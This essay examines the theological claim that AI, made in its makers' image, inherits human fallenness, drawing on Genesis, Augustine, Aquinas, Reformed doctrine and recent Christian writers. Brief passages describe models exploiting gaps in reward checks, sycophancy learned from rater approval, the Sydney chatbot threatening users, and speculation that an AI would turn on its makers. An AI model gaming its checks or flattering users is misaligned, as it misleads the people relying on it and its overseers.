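# AI as Made in the Image of Its Human Makers

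## The image of God, and what it means to reverse it

The image of God, in Latin *imago Dei*, is the teaching from the first chapter of Genesis that God made human beings in his own likeness. Jews and Christians share it, and Christians base much of what they believe about human nature and human worth on it. Some theologians now extend the idea to artificial intelligence, which they call an *imago hominis*, an image of humanity, because people build it in their own likeness. Christians also hold that humanity turned away from God, in the event they call the Fall, and that this damaged human nature. If AI is modeled on damaged human nature, it may carry the damage too.

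People dispute almost every step of that argument. Much of it depends on what the original doctrine means, and Christians have never settled that either.

### The texts in Genesis

The theologian Søes notes in *Image of God (Imago Dei)* that the Old Testament mentions the image explicitly in only three places, all in Genesis. In Genesis 1:26 God says, "Let us make man in our image, after our likeness", and gives humans rule over the animals. In the next verse he creates them, male and female. Genesis 5 opens by repeating that God made humans in his likeness, and its third verse uses both "image" and "likeness" to describe how Seth resembles his father, Adam. In Genesis 9:6, after the flood, God forbids people to shed human blood because he made human beings in his image.

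In Genesis, Adam and Eve disobey God in chapter 3, and by chapter 6 violence fills the earth, yet God still appeals to the image in chapter 9. The biblical scholar Middleton (2015), in *Image of God*, takes Genesis 5:1 and 9:6 as evidence that people remain in the image after sin.

None of these verses defines the image. The Hebrew noun is *tselem*, which often means something solid, such as a statue. *Creating in Our Own Image* (Herzfeld, 2002), an article by a computer scientist who also trained in theology, notes that translators have rendered it elsewhere in the Old Testament as "duplicate", "idol" and even "painting". The article cites a statue of a local ruler found in Syria in 1979. Its inscription refers to the statue twice by the Aramaic form of *tselem* and twice by the Aramaic form of *demut*, the Hebrew word that English Bibles translate as "likeness". Biblical scholars today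 treat the two Hebrew words as near synonyms, which is a problem for an old and influential theory of the Fall that depends on separating them.

Scholars also dispute the Hebrew prefix in "in our image", which can mean "as" or "according to". If God made people *as* his image, then the human being is the image. The German scholar Gerhard von Rad favoured this translation and compared humanity to the statues that kings set up in distant provinces. If God made people *according to* his image, then the image is a pattern that God already had, and people share in it. Søes prefers this second reading but concedes that grammar alone cannot settle the question. The distinction carries over to machines. Anyone who makes a thing according to a pattern has to have a pattern in mind, so an engineer building something humanlike has to start from some idea of what a human being is.

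### Three readings, and a fourth

On the substantive reading, the image is a property that people have. The usual candidate is reason, which Greek philosophers had already ranked as the most godlike human faculty. Later writers added will, conscience and self-awareness. Augustine, the North African bishop whose work shaped Western theology, found the image in memory, understanding and will, which he thought mirrored the Trinity (the Christian belief that the one God is Father, Son and Spirit). This reading dominated Christian thought for well over a thousand years. It has fewer defenders now, partly because researchers have found at least partial forms of most of the supposedly unique mental capacities in other animals (Dorobantu, 2022, *Imago Dei in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*). It also raises the uncomfortable question of whether infants and people with severe cognitive disabilities,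 who may have less of the property, bear less of the image.

On the functional reading, to be made in God's image is to be given the task of ruling the earth as his representative. Most Old Testament scholars now hold some version of this reading. Egyptians and Mesopotamians called certain kings the image of a god, meaning that the god ruled through them, and according to Middleton, the writer of Genesis took this royal title and gave it to everyone. Critics object that talk of dominion licenses the abuse of animals and land. Middleton answers that the model for human rule is the God of Genesis 1, who creates without violence and shares power with his creatures. Theologians of disability object that if the image is a job, people who cannot do the job seem to fall short of the image. *Does Artificial Intelligence Change Our Understanding of the Imago Dei?* (Lumbreras, 2022) summarises their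 case.

The relational reading owes most to the Swiss theologian Karl Barth. He argued that the image exists in relationship itself, first between people and God and then among people, rather than in anything a person is or does. He based this on the plural in "let us make" and the words "male and female", and saw these relationships as a reflection of those within the Trinity. He later set out four criteria for a genuine encounter, which Herzfeld applies to robots. The relational reading gives everyone the same standing whatever their abilities. Its critics reply that it is a theological postulate with no evidence that an outsider could check.

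Herzfeld sums up the three with the verbs to be, to do and to encounter. The Jesuit theologian Jiménez-Rodríguez (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Instrument, Imago Dei or Figura Hominis?*, adds a fourth, to become, as part of a Christ-centred reading that starts from the New Testament, where Paul calls Christ the image of God (2 Corinthians 4:4). On this view nobody else is yet the finished image, and people grow into it, with God's help, by coming to resemble Christ. Middleton reports a sharper phrasing by the American theologian David Kelsey, in which Christ is the image of God and human beings are the image of the image. A machine modelled on people would then be one step further removed, and its model would be unfinished as well as damaged. Kelsey did not draw that consequence, but it follows easily from what he wrote.

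### How far the Fall damaged the image

Irenaeus, a bishop in second-century Gaul, gave the first influential answer. He distinguished between the words "image" and "likeness" in Genesis 1:26. The "image" is the structure that makes someone human, and it survives the Fall. The "likeness" is a resemblance to God that people receive through God's Spirit, and they lost it through sin. Scholars describe the surviving part differently. Middleton lists rationality and freedom, while Søes stresses that Irenaeus counted the body too. Irenaeus's wording favours Søes, since he insists in *Against Heresies (Book V, Chapter 6)* that God made "man, and not [merely] a part of man" in the likeness of God. He also thought of Adam as a child whose growth was interrupted by the Fall and starts again with salvation. His distinction between image and likeness fails as a reading of the Hebrew, since the two words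 mean much the same, but the idea that one part survives and another is lost outlasted that reading.

Augustine wrote in early works that sin had erased the image from the soul, but in the later books of *On the Trinity* he held that memory, understanding and will remain in everyone, sinners included, so that people keep at least a capacity for God. Thomas Aquinas, the leading theologian of the medieval church, developed this into three degrees. All people are images of God by nature, because they have minds that can know him. Those whom God's grace has made righteous are images in a fuller sense, and the blessed in heaven are images most fully of all. Catholic teaching still broadly follows this view. It holds that the Fall wounded human nature, darkening the mind, weakening the will and inclining people towards sin, but did not wholly corrupt it, and that grace can heal and complete it.

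The Protestant reformers thought this far too mild. Martin Luther identified the image with the righteous life that Adam led before the Fall, and he held that sin destroyed it completely. John Calvin's position is less clear. Søes reports that Calvin spoke of the image as annihilated, and as something that people can know only when Christ restores it. Middleton finds two images in Calvin, a formal one that makes people human and a material one that consists in living rightly. The two accounts are consistent if sin destroyed only the material image. Theologians in Calvin's Reformed tradition speak of total depravity, which means that sin has reached every faculty, including thought, desire and choice, not that everyone behaves as badly as possible. The loss includes knowledge. According to the Westminster Confession, a seventeenth-century Reformed statement of faith, God endowed the first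 humans with "knowledge, righteousness, and true holiness", a passage quoted in The Gospel Coalition's *Man as the Image of God*.

Lutherans then quarrelled over a question that bears closely on copying. Matthias Flacius, a follower of Luther, argued that original sin (the damaged state into which people are born, as distinct from the wrongs they commit) had replaced the image of God and become the sinner's very nature. The Formula of Concord, the Lutheran settlement of 1577, rejected this and distinguished human nature, which God made and which is good, from its corruption. If the two were the same, it argued, Christ could not have taken on human nature without taking on sin.

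None of these writers was thinking about machines, but anyone who claims that AI inherits human flaws has to answer the question they were arguing about, which is what parts of human nature are damaged. Suppose someone builds a machine that copies only human reasoning. If Irenaeus is right, the builder has copied a part that survived. What people lost came from God's Spirit, which no engineer can copy, so the machine would lack something good without necessarily containing anything bad. A Catholic would expect the machine to reason mostly well, but with weaknesses and bad inclinations carried over from the people it was modeled on. A Reformed theologian holds that every human faculty is damaged, so even a machine restricted to logic would be a copy of something damaged.

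The Reformed premise therefore supports the strongest claim about inheritance, which is also the hardest to test. If every human faculty is corrupt, almost any fault in a machine will look inherited, and it is difficult to say what finding would count against the theory. The Formula of Concord instead treats the corruption as distinct from human nature. On that view, copying the nature need not copy the corruption, and anyone who claims that it does has to show how the fault passes to the machine. This is a fair requirement whether or not one accepts Lutheran theology.

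### How the reversal entered the study of AI

The reversal entered theology through writing about robots. In the 1990s Anne Foerst, a theologian who taught a course on God and computers at MIT, wrote about Cog, a humanoid robot being built there. According to Counterbalance's *Artificial Intelligence, Robotics, and Theological Anthropology*, she thought the feelings Cog stirred in people deserved theological reflection. Mary Gerhart and Allan Russell expressed the reversal in the title of their 1998 reply to her, "Cog Is to Us as We Are to God".

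Herzfeld developed the idea in her 1999 doctoral thesis at the Graduate Theological Union in Berkeley, *Imago Dei/Imago Hominis*. She presented a paper on the subject in 2000 and published it as an article in June 2002. Her book *In Our Image*, published that spring, treats the subject more fully. She observed that theologians asking what people share with God, and computer scientists asking what a machine should share with people, had come up with the same three answers.

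The substantive reading matches symbolic AI, the field's early programme. Its researchers assumed that thinking is combining symbols according to rules, so intelligence could exist in any material able to hold the symbols. On this view, intelligence is a property an individual has, regardless of what the individual does with it. The approach worked well in small closed worlds such as chess and was useful in medical diagnosis. It failed at things a two-year-old can do, such as recognising a face in different settings or following a simple story. The programs had no common sense and would have needed an enormous number of facts. According to Herzfeld, researchers had all but abandoned the approach by 2002, much as theologians had moved away from reason as the image.

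Herzfeld pairs the functional reading with AI that performs tasks. The machine acts as a deputy for humans, as humans do for God, and it doesn't matter whether it thinks as they do. Her example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion. It examined 200 million moves a second and looked fourteen moves ahead, but it had no intuition and could not learn. Herzfeld found this approach productive but unsatisfying. Nearly every computer program does something that people used to do, so defining AI by its function doesn't distinguish it from ordinary software. She also thought that this approach gives rise to fears of replacement, because anyone who defines human beings by what they accomplish has reason to worry about a machine that accomplishes more.

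Herzfeld chose the Turing Test and the social robots at MIT as examples of the relational reading. In the test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Herzfeld counted this as relational because the machine succeeds by holding a conversation. The MIT robots, Cog and Kismet, were meant to learn as infants do, by interacting with the people around them. In her account, Turing considered the objection that a judge could identify the machine by its accuracy at arithmetic, and replied that a machine built for the game would not try to get the sums right. Herzfeld concluded that mistakes and hesitation are marks of being human. This bears on later arguments about inherited flaws, because a machine that aims to pass for a person has a reason to copy human error as well as human skill.

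The match between AI and theology is looser than it first appears. In a profile by CSB/SJU, her university, Herzfeld says that AI tried the three approaches in the same order as theology. That order fits the robots, but Turing's paper is older than symbolic AI. His test could also belong under function, since conversation can be described as another task, and Herzfeld grants that only the machine's outward performance counts in the test. She responds by treating the test as necessary for relationship but not sufficient. For Barth, relationship also required mutual understanding, freely given help and other things that a transcript cannot establish.

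Herzfeld asked which part of themselves AI researchers were trying to copy, and what the choice revealed about them. She did not list the faults one should expect in the result. She saw danger largely in people's motives and in what they might do with the machines. The headings in her book's chapter "Why Create an Artificial Intelligence? A Christian Critique" give a concern for each reading: cybernetic immortality for the substantive, expanded dominion for the functional, and being alone in the cosmos for the relational. Her article ends with a warning about idolatry, which is giving to something made the trust or devotion owed to God. People who look to AI for the relationship that will make them whole, she writes, will have created "a stand-in for God in our own image". Her original plan may have leaned further towards sin and its remedy, since Counterbalance lists the thesis proposal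 under the subtitle *Artificial Intelligence and the Human Need for Redemption*. But the expectation that reason-like machines will show one set of faults and ruler-like machines another is an inference from her scheme, not a claim she made.

Herzfeld's examples are also old. In 2002 she could write that no computer had come close to passing Turing's test. Jiménez-Rodríguez starts from a later situation, in which companies have since 2022 released systems whose output readers cannot tell from human writing. These systems blur Herzfeld's categories, since people both talk to them and give them tasks. More importantly, the engineers Herzfeld described picked a human trait and tried to build it, whereas the makers of a language model train it on large amounts of human writing, and it can end up with traits that nobody picked.

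### How a current language model is made

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in text and gives a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Companies publish few details about their newest models, and the order and mix of training steps vary, but the main stages are well known.

Pretraining comes first and accounts for most of the model's knowledge. The developers gather an enormous amount of mostly human-written text, including web pages, books, articles and computer code. The model is given a passage with the continuation hidden and predicts the next word. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that followed. For example, after "In the beginning God created the heaven and the", the penalty is about 1.6 if the model gave "earth" a probability of 0.2; it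 is about 0.1 if the probability was 0.9. An automatic procedure then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller. After trillions of such predictions, the model has learned grammar, facts and styles of argument, because all of these help predict what a writer will put next. It has also learned prejudices and common mistakes, which help for the same reason, since the penalty does not distinguish a true sentence from a false one that people often write.

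A model at this stage continues text but does not reliably answer questions until it is trained on human feedback. Developers usually begin by showing the model examples of good answers. Then people compare pairs of answers to the same question and mark the one they prefer, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score. In the usual design, the gap between two scores determines the predicted chance that people will prefer the higher-scoring answer, and a gap of one point corresponds to about 73 per cent. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score well, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Some companies have another AI system do part of the judging, according to written principles.

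The target here is approval. People tend to approve of answers that are correct and clear, but also of answers that flatter them or sound sure. Before chatbots of this kind were in wide use, Lumbreras made a related point about robots that imitate facial expressions. She wrote that such a robot may have learned its sympathetic look from training "which had as its target the approval of the human", in which case the look is not evidence of sympathy.

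Adjusting a model to raise a score is already a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and becomes more likely to repeat what earned a reward. In recent models, developers use it on a large scale with rewards that need no human rater. The model attempts a mathematics problem and a program checks the answer, or it writes software and tests check whether the software works. The model may make thousands of attempts at one kind of task and keep methods that no human wrote down. People still choose the tasks and write the checks. If a check has a gap, the model earns the same reward for exploiting the gap as for solving the problem.

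## The argument that fallen makers build fallen machines

Several Christian writers think that the people who build AI pass their own damaged nature on to it. Gregory McKenzie, then a doctoral student at Liberty University, an evangelical university in Virginia, makes this argument in *Sons of Disobedience and their Machines* (2021). He thinks Christians who write about AI have relied too much on philosophy. They argue that machines will never think as people do, because computers only follow step-by-step rules while human minds do something more. McKenzie accepts this difference but thinks the main problem remains, because the programmers are still sinners.

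McKenzie starts from the Reformed view that sin has reached every human faculty. The theologian Anthony Hoekema, whose definition he uses, adds that people do not by nature act out of love for God. McKenzie concludes that a machine that copies human thought or action is "simply emulating, replicating, and mimicking a fallen creature". He holds that depravity passes into the machine through its programming, and adds in a footnote that computers are so reliable that they would copy human fallenness "infallibly".

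McKenzie also connects the desire for such machines to Genesis 3, where the serpent promises Eve that she will be like God. He sees the same wish to be like God in the mass collection of data, machines that never tire and surveillance that reaches everywhere, which he compares to God's knowledge, power and presence. He writes that people want AI because it is a perfected image of themselves.

McKenzie's boldest claim is that human sin makes a hostile AI almost certain. With ordinary computers, he argues, the hostility would come from the programmers and the nations that own the machines. If engineers ever built a machine that thinks without following rules, sin would infect that too, and it would probably turn on its makers as humanity turned on God. Neither reason makes hostility almost certain. The first is about how people use a tool, and they could use it the same way if it had inherited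 nothing from them. The second doesn't show that a machine infected by sin would revolt, since in McKenzie's own tradition every child inherits a sinful nature, yet most children do not attack their parents.

Stephen Driscoll, who works with Christian students at the Australian National University, is more even-handed. In *Made in Our Image* (2024), a book for general readers, he calls technology "something good but fallen". His example is the skill of making structures that bear weight, which Noah used for the ark, the people of Babel for their tower, and the Romans for the cross. In a podcast interview, the Centre for Christian Living's *God, artificial intelligence and you with Stephen Driscoll* (2024), he described sin as a constant and technology as a multiplier, since a man can do vastly more harm to his brother with a nuclear weapon than with a stick.

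That point about use would hold even if machines inherited nothing from people, since a nuclear weapon does not resemble whoever fires it. But Driscoll also argues that AI resembles people. Michael Collie's favourable review, *Stephen Driscoll* (2026), reports Driscoll's view that AI is "a consensus of sinners" and a mirror that gives people more of what they already are. Collie directs the organisation that gave the book a prize. In *From racism to blackmail, AI is learning from humanity’s sin*, Driscoll points to two Microsoft chatbots. Tay turned to Nazi talk within sixteen hours, and Sydney threatened users and tried to break up marriages. Tay is weaker evidence than it looks because some users set out to teach it to talk that way, though this is also one way for human malice to get into a machine.

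Church bodies have been more cautious. In 2019 the Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission, the public policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, published a statement of principles on AI. Its signatories affirm that AI, as a human-made tool, will be "inherently subject to bias", and want continual human oversight to reduce or remove the bias. They acknowledge that the Fall affected human invention but do not call AI itself fallen. Pope Leo XIV signed an encyclical, a formal letter of Catholic teaching, on 15 May 2026 (Holy See Press Office, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026). In it he treats AI as an imitation and holds that technology takes on characteristics of its makers. Those characteristics can be good or bad, so his claim is broader than McKenzie's and easier to defend.

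In *Towards a Socio-Theological Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Catholic theologian Hilary Okeke calls AI an image of humanity, "fashioned to imitate its maker". Okeke relies on Thomas Aquinas, who taught that beings with reason move themselves towards their ends, while things without reason need something else to move them. AI belongs to the second group, so it has no will for sin to corrupt. Okeke still expects AI to mirror or even amplify human bias, which Okeke says gets in through the data, the development of the system and its interaction with users.

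### The argument in steps

None of these writers sets the argument out formally. The following reconstruction is closest to McKenzie's version:

1. All human beings are fallen, and the damage reaches every human faculty.
2. People make AI in their own likeness, by copying human thought, speech and action.
3. A likeness takes on the damage of whatever it is a likeness of.
4. Therefore AI is damaged in the way its makers are.

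McKenzie states the first two premises. Non-Christian readers could replace the first with the milder claim that people are often selfish, prejudiced and vain, and much of the argument would still work. Some theologians would dispute the second, including those who prefer to call AI a *figura hominis*, a figure of the human. McKenzie never states the third premise, but he needs it to conclude that a copy of a fallen creature is itself fallen.

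The third premise is false as it stands, because the maker of a likeness copies some features and leaves out others, which might include a flaw. A photograph of a lame man doesn't reproduce his limp, and a pocket calculator does arithmetic without the slips people make.

McKenzie could reply that every human faculty is damaged, so there is no undamaged part to copy. But a damaged faculty can still give correct results. A dishonest accountant can add correctly, and a machine that copies only his arithmetic does not copy his dishonesty. The Reformed premise that every faculty is damaged means that any part of a machine could inherit the damage, but it does not show that any particular part does.

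McKenzie also points out that nothing people create is perfect. Christianity Today's earlier article *Does Image of God Extend to Robots Too* similarly says that sinful creatures "cannot help but imbue our creations with flaws". Both statements are plausible, but a flawed product need not have its maker's flaws. A bridge may collapse because its designer misjudged the wind, but that mistake does not give the bridge human vices such as vanity or greed.

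A much older story shows the same difference. In the Talmud, a collection of rabbinic law and discussion, the rabbi Rava teaches that the righteous could create a world if they wished (Sanhedrin 65b). He cites a verse from Isaiah about sins separating people from God, implying that sin limits their power to create. Rava then creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira, who speaks to him and gets no answer. Zeira concludes that one of his colleagues made the man, and tells him to return to his dust. The order of the passage suggests that the man was mute because of sin, though the link is not explicit. If so, his maker's sin left him without speech, but nobody in the story accuses him of wickedness. Language models have the opposite profile, since they are best at speech.

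The third premise needs to be revised to a more defensible claim, that a likeness takes on a human flaw when something in the way people make it passes the flaw on. The argument then has to show how a flaw passes from people to the machine.

### Three routes

The most direct way for makers' faults to get into a machine is through the makers' aims. Someone has to decide what a system is for and what counts as success. If a company wants to keep people looking at a screen for as long as possible, its engineers can build a system that does that, and the system will serve the company's greed even if everybody involved does careful work. McKenzie is thinking of this when he says that people should fear the programmers first and the machine second. Machines could inherit faults this way long before language models, and they don't have to resemble anyone to do so.

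Human flaws can also reach a machine through the human record, which is a newer route, at least on its present scale. A language model picks up human prejudices from that record in pretraining. A writer in The Melbourne Anglican (2025) says that training of this kind "reflects our fallen nature". Driscoll's account of how models learn helps explain why the flaws can spread. He says a neural network has far too little memory to store the internet, so it has to find general principles. A network that learns addition cannot memorise every possible sum, so it finds a method that works for all of them. If prejudice is common in the record, a model may learn it as a general principle too, and apply it to people the record never mentions.

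The remaining route is human approval. People like flattery, so training a model on their feedback rewards it. The resulting fault is called sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or good advice. An article in The Melbourne Anglican compares this to a New Testament warning that people will gather teachers to suit their own passions (2 Timothy 4:3), and says that AI becomes one of those teachers. A model could learn to flatter from raters who enjoy flattery but never flattered anyone themselves, so its fault is closer to a complement of theirs than a copy.

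Okeke's list of data, development and user interaction roughly matches these three routes. A machine may acquire a flaw through any of them without being guilty of it, because only an agent answerable for its actions can be guilty.

### A hiring model

Suppose a company wants a program to rank the thousands of job applications it receives. Its managers have previously considered 1,000 men and 1,000 women who were equally qualified, and hired 300 of the men and 200 of the women. The company uses records of these decisions to train a model to predict what the managers would do.

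The model's penalty works as it does in pretraining. If the model gives every applicant a 25 per cent chance, its average penalty is about 0.562. If it gives men 30 per cent and women 20 per cent, the average falls to about 0.556. The improvement is small, but training pushes the model towards it. The model learns to favour men without being told to, because the company trained it to predict the decisions of managers who favoured men.

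The model can be more biased than the people it copied, because ranking applicants by score can turn a moderate bias into a much stronger one. Suppose another 2,000 applicants with the same qualifications apply the next year, and the company hires the 500 with the highest scores. Every man scores 0.3 and every woman 0.2, so all 500 jobs go to men, whereas the managers had given women two jobs in every five. The effect would be weaker with real applicants, who differ in many other ways.

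Deleting the applicants' sex from the records may not help, because other details, such as a women's college or a break from work to raise children, reveal it. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental hiring tool. The tool had learned from ten years of applications, most of them from men, and it marked down applications that contained the word "women's".

The company's aims could add a second flaw to the one that came from the record. Suppose it decides to look for staff who will accept the first salary it offers. The model would learn to favour people with few other options, such as those with debts or sick relatives to support. It would help the company exploit people even if every past decision had been fair. Even the original choice to predict the managers' decisions reflects the company's aims, since the company could have tried to predict who would do the job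 well, though that would have taken longer and cost more.

Once the program is running, recruiters rate its shortlists, and the company uses the ratings to adjust it. If recruiters prefer applicants who remind them of themselves, the program learns to shortlist similar people. If it also writes a short explanation for each choice, it may learn to praise whatever the recruiter already seems to like. The managers behind the old hiring records made their decisions before the program existed, but the recruiters respond to what it produces, so it can learn how to win their approval.

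In principle the company could find out which route carried a given fault. It could correct the old decisions and retrain the model, keep the decisions but change the target, or bring in different raters. If the fault disappears after only one of these changes, that is good evidence that it came by the corresponding route. Such tests would meet the demand that follows from the Formula of Concord, to show how a fault passes to the machine.

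### Begetting and making

In Genesis 5:3, Adam fathers Seth in his own likeness, which Christians have often taken to mean that Seth received Adam's damaged nature. The verse is about a father and his son, so it does not show that an engineer passes on the same damage to a machine, though it can look at first like a proof text for the whole argument.

McKenzie sees the difficulty. He says that creating AI is making rather than begetting, and refers to a passage in *Mere Christianity* where C. S. Lewis explains why Christians say that God begot Christ but made the world. Lewis says that people beget things of their own kind and make things of a different kind. Beavers, for example, beget beavers but build dams. Even a statue that looks very much like a man is not a man.

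This rules out any argument that AI is fallen because it belongs to the human family. It doesn't affect the argument from routes, which doesn't depend on family. A forger's copy of a painting can reproduce a crack in the original without being its offspring. In Genesis 1, God makes human beings in his image without begetting them, so there is biblical precedent for a real likeness between a maker and something made.

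The reply gives up the comparison between a machine and a child. A child receives a whole human nature whether or not the parents want it to, while a machine receives only what its makers put in or let in. Anyone who makes this reply can therefore no longer assume that all of the makers' damage passes to the machine, and has to argue for each flaw separately.

### Propagation and imitation

In 1546 the Council of Trent, where Catholic bishops responded to the Protestant reformers, decreed that Adam's sin passes to everyone "by propagation, not by imitation". The bishops were rejecting a view associated with Pelagius, a monk who wrote around 400, that Adam harmed later generations by setting a bad example, which they were free not to follow. The bishops held that people are born in a damaged state, before they have copied anyone.

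A language model has no ancestors and learns by imitating examples. By Trent's definition, it can repeat the things that sinful people say and do without being in the state of original sin. Protestants cannot easily avoid the same conclusion. According to the Westminster Confession, the corrupted nature passes to those who descend from Adam and Eve "by ordinary generation", and machines do not descend from them. McKenzie goes further than the standard documents of his Reformed tradition allow when he speaks of machines infected by sin, unless he means this figuratively.

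Defenders can accept all this and keep most of their argument. They need only claim that the machine's faults come from people who have original sin, not that the machine has it too. The hiring model rejects women in either case. But defenders do have to give up the idea that a single condition underlies all the separate faults, and that fixing one would therefore leave the rest in place.

None of these writers says so, but it follows that Pelagius would be roughly right about machines, even though he was wrong about people on the Catholic and Reformed view. If a model goes wrong only because it had bad examples, better examples should correct it. A theologian who is pessimistic about human nature could consistently be quite hopeful about retraining a model.

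### What else a machine might inherit

If people kept something of God's image after the Fall, as Genesis 9:6 suggests, the machines they make in their own image should inherit some good traits as well. These can reach a machine by the same routes as the bad ones. The human record contains patient teaching and honest apologies as well as prejudice, and a model trained on it will learn to predict both. Raters reward flattery, but they also reward clear and truthful answers. Some makers have generous aims.

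McKenzie grants that technology can save lives and increase the food supply, but he treats these as good uses of a tool rather than as goods that the machine takes from its makers. Driscoll, as Collie reads him, expects AI both to help and to hurt people because they made it in their image. Driscoll recommends it for translating the Bible and as a conversation partner, and he thinks it can teach theology if readers check what it tells them. Charles Sherlock, another reviewer of the book, thinks Driscoll is wrong on a separate point, that grace is the opposite of nature. Sherlock cites Aquinas's principle that grace perfects nature and does not destroy it. If that is right, human nature still has good in it for a machine to copy.

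The Reformed theologian John Calvin admired the pagan writers of Greece and Rome for their law, medicine and mathematics, and he thought that anyone who despised the truth in their work insulted the Spirit of God who gave it. Later Reformed writers called this common grace, the good gifts God gives to everyone, believers or not. A model trained on the human record would reflect the results of common grace as well as the results of sin.

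A Reformed critic might reply, citing the second half of Hoekema's definition, that even the best human work lacks love of God as its motive, so the machine's good work must lack it too. A machine that loves nothing does lack this motive, as a hammer does, but it did not inherit the lack from anyone.

The argument becomes less alarming and much easier to test if makers pass on their strengths as well as their flaws. A machine made in their likeness should have recognisably human faults alongside recognisably human strengths. Its faults should also change when the makers' aims, the written record or the raters change. A fault that no human has, and that nobody wrote about or rewarded, would need another explanation. These are inferences from the argument, and none of its defenders has offered them as predictions.

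### Whether flawed people can correct a flawed likeness

The Southern Baptist signatories want human oversight to deal with bias in AI, but the overseers are sinners too. The writer in The Melbourne Anglican sees the same problem in training AI on written principles, and expects the method to falter because the principles also come from sinful minds. McKenzie makes the point more broadly. He argues that people are trying to perfect themselves with AI, but a sinful technique cannot perfect a sinful creature. He thinks only Christ can fundamentally change people. Neither writer suggests that a machine could be changed this way, so any remedy would have to come through the people who make and use it.

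Both set a very high standard: the writer in The Melbourne Anglican asks whether training can produce righteousness, and McKenzie asks whether technology can produce perfection. They may well be right that neither is possible. But a company that wants its hiring model to stop turning away qualified women is asking for much less. People with faults correct one another's work all the time. An editor who makes spelling mistakes can still find them in someone else's article, and in his saying about the speck and the log, Jesus assumes that people see their neighbours' faults more easily than their own (Matthew 7:3–5).

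How well people can correct a machine's faults depends largely on whether they share the same faults themselves. Suppose three people check a model's decisions, and each misses 30 per cent of the unfair ones. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss the same unfair decision only 2.7 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If they share the same blind spot, they will all miss the same 30 per cent, and the second and third checkers will catch nothing that the first missed.

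The doctrine of sin holds that everybody is in the same fallen condition, but that condition does not have to lead everybody to make the same mistakes. Pride may lead one manager to favour graduates of her own university and another to favour graduates of his, and each will notice what the other is doing. But almost everyone likes being agreed with, so a whole panel of raters may reward a flattering answer without any of them noticing. If this is right, people should find it easier to remove prejudices that divide them than to remove sycophancy.

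Another difficulty, according to Driscoll, is that the correctors would have to agree on what counts as correct. He says people agree on neither the purpose of the human race nor morality. Some think they exist to eat, drink and be merry, and others to glorify God. He considers modernist, postmodernist and consensus-based approaches to morality and finds problems with all three. So the disagreement that helps people catch one another's mistakes also makes it harder for them to settle on a standard.

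Driscoll then argues that a truly moral machine could be dangerous. In the Bible, human beings are in danger from God because he is perfectly just. He nearly wipes them out in the flood, and Paul describes his anger at human wickedness in Romans 1. Driscoll says such a machine would be angry with people too. For Christians, the answer to God's anger is the cross, where God is both just and merciful. The argument assumes a machine with broad moral judgement and some power to act on it, which a fair hiring model would not need. It also assumes that a machine could be truly moral without being merciful. Many Christians would say that mercy is part of being good, so a perfectly just machine without mercy would still be flawed.

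## If the likeness lies in reason and will

A theologian who places the image of God in the human mind has to explain how that mind goes wrong. Many Reformed writers hold that sin damaged reasoning itself. Augustine thought that people can still reason, but that their love of the wrong things misleads them. The American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr traced sin to the anxiety of a creature that is free and knows it will die. These explanations lead to different expectations about a machine modelled on human reasoning, though the expectations are inferences from what the writers believed about people.

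### Augustine and Aquinas on the mind

Augustine looks for the Trinity in the mind by asking what the mind cannot doubt about itself. In *On the Trinity (Book X)*, he notes that philosophers had taken the mind to be air, fire, blood, the brain or a collection of atoms, all of which they could doubt. But anyone who doubts is alive, remembers why he doubts, understands that he doubts and wants to be certain. Even a confused mind therefore has memory, understanding and will. These also contain one another, since a person can remember that he understands, and understand that he wills. Augustine concludes that the three are one mind, which is an image of the Trinity, though an inadequate one.

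In *On the Trinity (Book XIV)*, Augustine adds that the mind is God's image because it can remember, understand and love God, not merely because it remembers, understands and loves itself. A mind that attends only to itself is foolish, though it keeps the capacity to remember, understand and love God.

In Augustine's account, the mind begins to go wrong when it wants to own the good things it sees in God instead of receiving them as a gift. It turns away from God, finds that nothing else is enough, and becomes absorbed in whatever it can get. After a long attachment to physical things, it carries images of them within itself and can no longer tell itself apart from those images. Augustine uses this to explain why some philosophers thought the mind was made of fire or air. They knew the mind, because nothing is closer to a mind than itself, but they had added something to it that came from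 their attachment to bodies. In Book XII of the same work, he says that the decline starts with pride, when the soul loves its own power, and that covetousness follows.

Augustine says that the mind keeps its rational understanding through all this, so that it can still judge. He writes that even the ungodly rightly praise and blame many things in human conduct, by rules they do not follow themselves. He takes an example from the Psalms, a man who heaps up treasure without knowing who will get it. If this man had to give up either his treasure or his mind, he would keep his mind, because he can still tell that it is worth more, even though he does not live accordingly.

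Aquinas adopted much of this in Question 93 of his *Summa Theologiae* and made it more exact. An image, he says, must be a copy as well as a likeness, so one egg is not the image of another, however alike they look. The copy must also share the original's species, or at least some mark of it, as a copper figure of a man shares a man's shape. Creatures resemble God by existing, by living and by understanding, and Aquinas thinks only understanding brings them close enough to be images. Everything else in nature bears only a trace of God, as ashes are a trace of fire.

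Elsewhere in the *Summa*, Aquinas writes that sin dulls reason especially in practical matters. For example, a dishonest accountant can still add, but he will probably reason badly about what he owes his clients.

### If reason itself is corrupt

A Reformed theologian who takes total depravity to cover reasoning as well as desire would say that people reason badly and are good at finding reasons for what they already want to do. A machine modelled on their reasoning should make the same mistakes with evidence and produce the same excuses. Researchers have looked for such mistakes by giving language models the reasoning problems that psychologists set for people. McKenzie comes close to this expectation, but the particular errors are an inference from the doctrine.

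Suppose a landlord has persuaded himself that raising the rent is good for his tenants because it will teach them to budget. Landlords, employers and kings have for centuries written down arguments that what benefits them is also good for the people under them. A model trained on these arguments can produce them for any landlord, even though it doesn't profit from the rent itself.

The American Reformed philosopher Gordon Clark went further than most. According to Herzfeld, he identified the image with reason, partly because Christ is the Logos, or Wisdom, of God. He understood sin as incomplete knowledge or a malfunctioning of the mind, and remarked that in heaven people will no longer make mistakes, "even in arithmetic". Herzfeld jokes that, if so, computers have perhaps brought us "a bit of heaven on earth".

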